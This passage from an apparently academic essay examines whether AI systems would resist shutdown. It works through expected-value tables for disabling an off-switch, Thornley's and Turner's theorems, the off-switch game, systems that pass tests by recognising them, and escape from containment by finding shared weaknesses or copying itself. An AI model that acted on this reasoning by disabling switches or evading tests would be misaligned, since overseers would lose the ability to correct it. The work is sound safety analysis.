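where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* is how much of its goal a shutdown would destroy, *c* is the cost of disabling the switch and *d* is the cost it puts on defiance. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of leaving the switch | Value of disabling it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 | Disable |
| Defiance costs 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Leave |
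| The task will be over before anyone could shut the system down | 1.00 | 0.95 | Leave |
| After a shutdown, another system finishes the task nine times in ten | 0.97 | 0.95 | Leave |
| The task yields 1 a day for 100 days, and the possible shutdown comes after the first day | 70.30 | 99.95 | Disable |

In the hundred-day case, the penalty for disabling the switch would have to exceed 29.65 to keep the system from doing so. A longer task would require a larger penalty, and for a task with no end, the required penalty has no limit. With a single task worth 1, a shutdown can never destroy more than 1, so a penalty of 1 is always enough, however likely the shutdown.

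The argument that a system would resist correction is therefore strong when its goal is long-term and open-ended and the system gives it more weight than obedience, and weak when the goal is short-term and bounded. A bounded goal can still lead to resistance, as in the unmodified example. Designers also have to bound the right thing. A system whose goal is to be as certain as possible that a task is finished could go on checking its work forever, and a shutdown would interrupt the checking.

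### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what must be true of an agent's preferences for it to interfere with its own shutdown. He considers an agent that knows about its off-switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down depends partly on its preferences. He excludes programs such as MuZero, which, like AlphaGo, has no information about the people who could switch it off.

Thornley imagines a moment at which such an agent can influence whether people press its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, which makes it less likely, or try to cause the pressing, which makes it more likely. Its choice changes nothing else. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with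 the button pressed.

This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome to a lower one.
- It does not mind probability moving between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
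- It does not care about tampering as such, so two courses of events that differ only in whether it tampered are equally good to it.

In outline, the proof compares a future *P* in which the button is pressed with a future *U* in which it isn't. Since the agent doesn't care about tampering as such, its three choices differ only in how likely they make *P*. An agent that prefers *U* wants *P* to be as unlikely as possible, and prevention gives *P* the lowest probability, *f*.

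The theorem also covers agents whose goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every state of the world has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. An agent that maximised this reward would switch itself off at the first opportunity, so it would be fairly safe but would do no work.

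An obvious remedy is an agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley argues that this is hard to arrange if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. For example, an agent that prefers to discover more facts might shut down early or late, having discovered between zero and five. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent ranks "three facts, early" equal to "three facts, late", it must prefer "four facts, late" to "three facts, early", because it prefers four facts to three. Each early outcome can therefore tie with only one late outcome, so there are at most six ties. In the other 30 or more pairs the agent has a preference, which could give it a reason to tamper with the button.

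Tampering usually requires an agent to give something up, but Thornley argues that a patient agent may do it anyway. A useful fact-finder should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. Suppose that it will shut down after finding the 50 unless it spends the present step preventing the shutdown. If it stays on, it will find 101 facts at the next step, so given Thornley's other assumptions, it will give up the 50. A more patient agent would give up more. Designers could make agents impatient, but people want agents for long projects, and an agent that ignores later results is not much use for those.

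Designers could also train an agent to dislike tampering, which would remove the last of the six conditions. This dislike corresponds to *d* in the worked example. Thornley thinks it can be at most part of the solution, because nobody could be confident that the dislike was general enough or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or make a copy of itself that has no button. And a dislike strong enough in training might be too weak when the agent meets a much bigger opportunity. A system with a *d* of 0.30 would leave its switch alone in any number of trials with the single task, then disable it when given the hundred-day one.

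In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose treating a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task and is infinitely larger than the value of any task. In theory, this would remove the agent's incentive to resist. It might also make the agent useless, since the slightest chance of obstructing a shutdown would outweigh all its work. Developers would also still have to find a way to train an agent to value shutdown this way.

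Thornley favours giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one of them becomes slightly better. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins efficiently within a run of any given length, but chose between lengths at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents pass up rewards. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent steps on the button and picks up both coins on the board. One of the new agents steps on it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

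The objection is fair when the extra time is harmless, but when an agent gains that time by defying an order to stop, the designers intended it to lose the coins. An agent that is neutral about all extensions treats both cases the same. Still, these experiments are evidence against the claim that goal-directed systems *must* resist shutdown. They suggest that resistance depends on design, and that systems designed without it may accomplish less.

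### How many goals favour staying on

Thornley's theorems concern an agent whose preferences are given, and do not show which preferences an AI system is likely to have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approach that question by counting goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a numerical reward, and an agent that moves between them to collect as much reward as possible.

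They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible assignments of reward:

> POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E [ *V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

*R* is an assignment of rewards, and *V*<sub>R</sub> is the most reward an agent could collect from state *s* onwards if *R* were its goal. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot influence, and E is the average over assignments. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of being permanently off is 1/2, because only one reward is available. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

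The main results do not depend on rewards being random in this way. Suppose an agent can either switch off permanently or enter a room with two places where it could stay indefinitely. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it chooses the outcome with a reward of 3, so it switches off in two of the six assignments and enters the room in the other four. If the room had 99 places to stay, switching off would be best in only one in a hundred assignments.

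Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for environments with certain symmetries. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if one keeps the maze and the ghosts but shuffles the rewards, avoiding immediate death is still better under most assignments, because a living player can reach thousands of endings that a dead one cannot. They infer that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

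The results apply only to agents that choose perfectly in finite, fully visible worlds, which no real system does. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, and Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned behaviour. But Turner has warned against assuming that a trained system pursues the reward its trainers used. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on these theorems, repeats his warning and calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

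The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, casts doubt on convergence by asking what follows if an agent's basic desires are random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, a bias towards keeping one's present desires, and some tendency to keep options open. But he does not find that random desires make an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. The bias towards leaving less to chance does not settle whether it would, because an agent can remove a gamble either by disabling its off switch or by switching itself off.

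Gallow's conclusion conflicts less with that of Turner and colleagues than it may seem. If staying on led to a single ending and switching off led to another, each would be best under half the ways of assigning value to those endings. The bias comes from the number of options, and survival matters only because it usually leaves more of them. A defender can reply that this is enough for the argument, because a system that stays on today will have many options tomorrow, including switching itself off, and a system that is off will have none.

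The defender's reply works well for shutdown but less well for power over people. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Correction can also mean changing a system's goals while leaving it running. In the worked example, replacing the goal would stop the system from finishing the original task, just as turning it off would. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to do this because it no longer has the goal. This may well show that giving up a goal is not irrational, but an agent that ranks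 possible futures by its present goal could still resist reprogramming, since futures in which it has been reprogrammed will usually rank low. Gallow's finding about keeping one's desires also supports the defenders here.

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic question of what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom's argument needs an answer because it relies on the claim that staying in operation promotes an agent's goal. On one view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the worked example, disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 1. If the system could instead ask its operators for another hour, and they would almost certainly agree, disabling the switch would hardly improve on asking, and asking might have fewer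 drawbacks. A defender can avoid the word "promotes" by comparing all the available actions directly, as the example did with two. The conclusion then depends on which actions are available, which makes a general claim about almost any objective harder to support.

#### Whether the counts predict anything

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that counting reward assignments does not show how a particular agent will behave. He gives the example of a person who can help an old woman across the street, which is worth 1 to him, or rob her, which is worth −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rob her, but it does not follow that he might easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of assignments that would make him wicked, but it does not make him any more likely to be wicked.

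He also proposes replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most assignments of reward favour going there. Either this solves the shutdown problem very easily, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, the number of states in a model is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

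Dreamland seems to show that counting states is not enough. A defender can say that real-world states differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as whether a disease has a cure or a company makes a profit, and that a system has more influence over such things if it is running. That seems right, but it is an argument about the kinds of goals that systems have, much like the worked example, and it relies little on counting.

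Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, so an arbitrary reward is not representative, but they add that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model an agent whose training settles its rewards only for the situations it met in training. In a new situation, the agent can accept shutdown or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any assignment of rewards under which shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes produces an assignment under which it is not, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Both assignments fit the training equally well. When there are many states to return to, only a small minority of the assignments that fit the training favour shutdown.

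This yields a prediction only if the agent is equally likely to learn any assignment that fits its training. Thorstad finds that implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also know not to steal an unattended albino snake. Modern systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

Thorstad is surely right that the assumption that all assignments are equally likely is false as stated. The defenders' best response is that a system can generalise well about snakes but badly about its own shutdown if its training included few examples of shutdown. Thornley's worry about an aversion that is too narrow is of this kind and does not depend on the assumption. Thorstad accepts that more training on shutdown requests and catastrophic risks might improve safety, but says the theorem does not prove this.

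### Uncertainty about what people want

In the worked example, the system knows exactly what its goal is worth and has nothing to learn from its operators. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot considering an action can switch itself off, act without giving a human the chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the action's value to the human, which the robot does not know.

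Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the action is worth 1 to the human and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −2.

> Act at once: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4
>
> Switch itself off: 0
>
> Wait for the human: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The robot does best to wait for the human, because a human who knows what the action is worth will stop the action only if it is harmful. The robot does not need a rule telling it to obey, since the off-switch protects it from its own mistakes about the goal.

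The robot has less reason to wait for the human's decision if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below one third. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the human errs less than about one time in fifty. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the trade-off designers would face. A robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational, but if it is too uncertain, it defers so much that it is of little use.

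Thorstad relies on this idea in his reply to Thornley. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would prefer to eat it, but also prefers to drop it *if asked*. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may have very bad consequences, especially if the person asking sounds alarmed. Also, for an agent that cares about people's wishes, ignoring a request is worse than carrying on without one.

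Both points depend on the agent's goals already including what people want. If they don't, a request to stop can have the opposite effect. If the system in the worked example cares only about its task, it treats the request mainly as evidence that a shutdown is more likely. If the chance of shutdown rises from 0.3 to 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.10, while disabling it is still worth 0.95. The penalty for defiance needed to deter the system therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.85. The same request would make the robot in the off-switch game more willing to stop.

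Thornley and Thorstad disagree about what training produces. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent could fall well short of that and still stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe. He says that his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him. The comparison is a little too favourable to his case, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, and a dog can do only limited harm. But he is right that imperfect obedience is a much weaker assumption than indifference to human wishes, and that Thornley's theorem does not show that the first leads to the second.

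### When resistance would be catastrophic

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines. The first is that certain things, such as money or power, would help an agent achieve many of its goals, and the second is that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that an agent will pursue something because it is useful therefore has to consider all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

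An argument for existential risk must also show that agents would resist shutdown even when their own actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many final goals. A system that wanted to cure patients or please its customers would have none left. Expecting resistance in these cases means assuming that the system gives human welfare no weight, or so little that other goals often outweigh it. Thorstad argues that neither assumption follows from instrumental convergence and that defenders of the argument have not supported either well enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about the strength of a desire for power. States seek power, but they do not destroy every rival, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

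Defenders have a good answer to the charge that agents would have to choose catastrophe knowingly. A system need not recognise a catastrophe as it approaches. It might resist correction early, when the stakes look ordinary, by hiding a fault or copying itself to another computer to finish a project. By the time people saw the danger, they might be unable to correct the system. This answer is much stronger if the system does not care about people, because one that did would presumably cooperate once they explained the danger, and its early resistance would then do less lasting harm.

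Defenders of the argument give several reasons to fear that a system's goal might not match what its trainers want. Trainers reward things that they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Russell imagines a system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives everyone tumours to test treatments. In a real experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. If Anyone Builds It describes the general worry as one of "indifference", since a system with strange goals could be dangerous without wanting to hurt anyone.

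When Thorstad put Russell's case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it rejected the plan to infect people and explained why. He argues that systems trained on a vast range of human writing are unlikely to misread a goal so crudely, and that no known case of a goal going wrong in training comes close to what the argument requires. A defender will point out that understanding an objection is different from giving it weight when choosing what to do. GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question and had no opportunity to carry out the plan. Although its answer is good evidence that it understood the objection, it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with a goal of its own.

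Thorstad also objects to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to argue for existential risk, because they concern how an agent would protect its plans from interruption and do not explain why those plans would include disempowering humanity. This is a gap in the larger argument, but it matters less for the third premise of the reply from goals, which concerns only resistance to correction. Thorstad does not expect his opponents or their critics to dispute that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, although he thinks the experiments so far provide little evidence about catastrophic ones.

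If that much is true, such a system already differs from a pathogen. But a system that resisted correction only when little was at stake would not add much to the risk of existential catastrophe. To add much, it would have to give its own goals more weight than people's urgent requests even when the stakes are highest. The theorems do not establish that training will produce such a system.

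## What changes when a hazard resists containment

The fourth premise of the reply from goals is that resistance makes a hazard much harder to contain. To test it, suppose that an AI system tries to stop people from correcting it because staying in operation serves its goals. People have long experience of threats that resist them, such as burglars, spies and armies, and have learned to guard against these differently from fires and floods.

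### Accidents and opponents

Safety engineers guard against accidents by estimating how often each part of a system fails, working out which combinations of failures would be disastrous, and adding backups until those combinations are rare enough. Security engineers guard against an opponent, who can study the backups and choose when and where to act. A lock that springs open one night in ten thousand is good enough against the wind, but that failure rate doesn't measure the risk from a burglar who has copied the key.

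In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) explain why the engineers' probabilities mislead when the threat can plan. The usual method multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and the damage it would do. But attackers may base their decisions on the defender's own estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn the ranking. They may avoid the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because those would probably fail. If they choose the middle one, the attacks the experts thought most likely had no chance of happening. Other attackers might trust the experts and choose the attack the experts think most likely to succeed. In that case a random ranking would have been just as accurate, because the attackers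 would have followed it too.

Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, attackers choose between plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had prepared. The defender can prepare thoroughly for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attackers, the standard method recommends preparing for B alone. If the attackers choose B, this saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for preparing for both.

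If the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work, four times in ten they will learn that it would not and switch to A. Preparing for B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but preparing for both saves 576,000, so a defender who follows the standard method chooses the worse defence. The defender estimated B's chances correctly but overlooked what the attackers might learn before choosing.

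Opponents can also wait. If a barrier fails on one day in 100, an accident on a random day has a 1% chance of getting past it, but an opponent who can recognise the bad day will get past it every time. The risk analyst Gregory Parnell similarly argues in Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can put risks in the wrong order and "may underestimate the risk".

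An attacker's ability to plan can sometimes help the defender. In Brown and Cox's example, attackers who can check both plans beforehand will give up if neither would work, so the chance of any attack falls from certainty to 72 per cent. Defenders can use this by making attacks look unpromising. Such deterrence is important in security but not in the analysis of accidents, because a building's strength does not affect whether an earthquake happens. An AI system that expected people to catch it might likewise do nothing, but a virus cannot be deterred.

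### Three barriers

A hazard that can plan its escape can be much harder to contain than one that escapes only by accident. Suppose three barriers stand between a hazard and the outside world, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the barriers share a weakness, and that if they do, a planner would find it. The chance of escape is then about 1 in 100, or ten thousand times as high.

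Safety engineers also worry about shared weaknesses. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators. But an accident has to hit the shared weakness by chance, while a planner can look for it. Let *w* be the chance that the barriers share a weakness, *q* the chance that the hazard hits or finds it, and *b* the chance that any one barrier fails by itself. Then

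> chance of escape = *w* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × *b*³

Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the shared weakness, and a planner always finds it. The table shows the result and how changing one figure affects it.

| Case | Accident | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 11 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Each barrier fails once in 1,000 times | 10 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| A shared weakness is ten times less likely | 2 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
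| The planner finds the weakness only one time in ten | 11 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

Making each barrier ten times more reliable does almost nothing against the planner. Finding and removing shared weaknesses helps much more. The last row is important for the fourth premise because it shows that resistance has to be competent to matter. A system that tried to escape but was bad at finding weaknesses might be hardly more dangerous than an accident. The formula favors the defenders, though, because it assumes that a planner does no better than chance when the barriers share no weakness.

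A virus can make up for its lack of planning by producing many variants. If the barriers share a weakness, and each new variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting it, the chance that at least one variant gets through is 63 per cent after 1,000 variants and 99 per cent after 5,000.

Planning has a clearer advantage over evolution when escaping containment takes several steps that are useless until the last one is complete. Evolution has trouble with such routes, as when HIV faces a combination of drugs, but a planner can take the early steps anyway. A planner can also wait until it expects to succeed, whereas a virus's failed variants may give people some warning.

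### Good behaviour under test

People usually find out whether a machine is safe by testing it. An AI system that could recognise a test, and had a reason to pass, might behave better because researchers were watching. Tests of a virus can also mislead, because a laboratory dish differs from a human body, but a virus does not behave better because it is being watched.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and that a faulty system would misbehave in half of all tests. The system then passes ten tests in a row. A faulty system would do this only about once in 1,000 times, so the chance of a fault falls to about 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that a faulty system would recognise nine in ten tests as tests and behave well in those, but misbehave in half of the rest. It would have a 95 per cent chance of passing any one test and about a 60 per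 cent chance of passing all ten. After the same ten results, the chance of a fault is still about 6 per cent. If a faulty system would recognise every test, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the developer runs.

Carlsmith adds that trying to correct the fault may make it harder to see. If trainers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. He also expects systems to fail visibly less often as they become more capable, whether or not their objectives improve, because they will better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice. Developers could then believe that a system's objectives had improved when it had only become better at hiding its faults.

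A test is still as informative as ever if the system cannot distinguish it from ordinary use, and developers may be able to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A machine can also recognise a test without having goals of its own, if people who want it to pass program it to do so. In 2015, US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced emissions while the test lasted.

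### Hazards that do not seek power

Carlsmith worries less about AI systems that do not seek power, because they can do only as much harm as their existing power allows and people would probably correct them in time. A faulty trading program might lose all the money in its account, but it would not try to gain access to a second account or keep people from closing the first. Even a system that seeks power can be easy to correct, as when a laboratory notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Correction would be much harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

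This is a reasonable comparison between two kinds of AI system, but it does not carry over to biology. A newly released virus starts with almost no power, but that does not limit the harm it can do. If each case infects three more people and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to about 4.8 million new infections in the fourteenth round. A computer worm that copies itself by fixed rules can also spread far beyond the first machine. Carlsmith's limit applies only to hazards that neither seek power nor copy themselves, so it cannot show that AI is harder to contain than an engineered pathogen.

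People also fail to correct some problems after noticing them. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He uses this history to argue that early warnings about AI may not be enough. The same history also weakens his suggestion that people would deal with a hazard that did not resist them, since carbon dioxide does not resist efforts to limit it.

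He is more cautious about what a resisting system could achieve. A system that seeks power may not get it, because it would face opposition from governments, companies and perhaps other AI systems. To become more capable, it might need a great deal of computing power and many experiments. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars and would be difficult to build in secret.

### Chips, electricity and networks

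A virus can be hard to contain even though it doesn't plan. It spreads through people rather than through infrastructure that could be switched off, and nobody can recall it after its release. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and eradicating it took a vaccine and a worldwide campaign.

An AI system needs chips, electricity and, to act at a distance, a network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends aiming containment at this infrastructure. According to the paper, it is enough at first to remove an escaped system's ability to operate freely, both locally and worldwide, without destroying it immediately.

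How easily people could shut down an AI system depends on how far it has spread. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but finding one that has spread more widely could be very difficult or effectively impossible. The paper suggests research into last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, which would also cut off homes and hospitals. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

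According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. Even then, switching off the original system may not undo its effects, because other people and machines may already have acted on what it produced.

A system that resisted could try to make each of these conditions fail, for example by hiding what it was doing or copying itself elsewhere. The conditions can also fail without resistance. If a hospital or a power company came to rely on a system, switching it off could be dangerous even if the system were indifferent to being off.

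Resistance therefore makes a capable AI system harder to contain, as the fourth premise claims, but not necessarily harder to contain than a contagious virus that resists nobody. While the system runs only on known computers, its operators have options that no health service has after the release of a virus. If it spread to unknown computers around the world, it would combine the reach of a pathogen with the foresight of an opponent, and could be worse than either. The reply from goals does not require AI to be the more dangerous technology, but someone who wants to conclude that it is would have to show that a system could spread in this way.

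### Differences that do not depend on goals

Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, also thinks that comparisons with biology are often misleading, but for reasons unrelated to resistance. He begins with the attack surface, a computer security term for all the points at which a threat could do harm. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have defences from evolution and medicine. AI could harm bodies too, but it could also do harm through computer systems, political institutions, infrastructure and the economy, few of which are known to be robust.

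Manheim also contrasts the mitigation and standards for biological risks with those for AI. Public health has large budgets and partly effective systems for fighting pandemics, and biological weapons are banned internationally. When he wrote, he thought that at most a few thousand people worked on AI risk, with perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. Laboratories that handle pathogens have clear safety standards, and rules specify which diseases to report and to whom, but he found nothing comparable for AI.

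Readers of Manheim's essay objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunology is not well understood. He replied that other hosts are similar to human bodies in the relevant ways, and that immunologists at least have reliable ways to test their ideas. Mirror bacteria are a more serious problem for his argument, because the body's evolved defenses might offer little protection against them.

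None of Manheim's three contrasts depends on goals. A worm that cannot plan could reach many of the same computer systems, and his remarks on mitigation and standards describe what people have done so far. A planner could exploit a large attack surface better by choosing its weakest point, but the surface would be large anyway. Defenders of arguments for AI risk could therefore still cite these contrasts if the reply from goals fails. The contrasts in mitigation and standards could disappear, however, if governments spent more on AI safety and passed laws about it.

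### The shutdown bills before Congress

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that several US states have started to pass laws on AI. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop these systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

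Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could issue an order if a system's unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which might happen through an ordinary malfunction. It could also issue one if a system resisted control by sabotaging a shutdown order or hiding its actions from monitoring. The company would carry out the order, since the bill does not give the government its own kill switch.

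By 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped it would pass before the current Congress ended in early January. In the Senate, John Kennedy tried to fast-track a similar proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked the attempt, arguing that the requirement could extend to search engines and medical software.

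A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, was rewriting it in November. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which proposals could become law.

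A legal duty to keep an off switch would be most useful while the company still controlled every copy of the system. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the possibility that an agent able to escape its limits could also disable the switch. The Kill Switch Act also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would have covered the July breach of the company Hugging Face, because that began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. The exclusion makes sense for accidents, since tests are meant to find failures where they can do little harm, but it is harder to justify for a system that might break out of the test.

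## Whether people can supply the goals that a pathogen lacks

According to the fifth premise, nothing else gives biotechnology or nanotechnology the resistance to containment that goals might give an AI system. A pathogen has no goals, but the people who release it may. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that a dangerous technology can cause an existential catastrophe only when an agent uses it, "through error or terror". When the use is deliberate, health authorities face both a pathogen and a group of people who can plan, hide and learn from failure. Whether this refutes the premise depends on how much the group can do, before and after the release, to make the pathogen harder to contain.

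### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1980s and 1990s, had the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* tells its history, drawing on interviews with members, some of them on death row, that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) used for their study of the group.

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995, Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan.

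The cult did several things that a virus cannot do. It avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes, presumably because the police could have traced an order. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Two years later it started again with a different biological agent. It also developed chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. In March 1995 members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*.

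The biological attacks seem to have harmed nobody. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. Bleek thinks it would have failed for several independent reasons, so solving one problem would only have exposed the next. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with the organisms he was trying to grow. The leaders had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical difficulties. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

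Aum is only one case, and a very strange one. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. The authorities were not especially alert either, since police took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The case still shows that a biological hazard can have a planner behind it, and that a planner who lacks the necessary skill may achieve very little, like the planner in the three-barrier example who rarely finds the shared weakness.

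### An AI system without goals and a person with them

Advanced AI might provide the skill that Aum lacked. An essay written in reply to Carlsmith argues that AI could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe without having goals of its own. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have agentic planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability, meaning the ability to outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering and persuasion. The essay objects that one system need not have all three. People can already plan and understand power, so a system with only the capability might be enough for a catastrophe.

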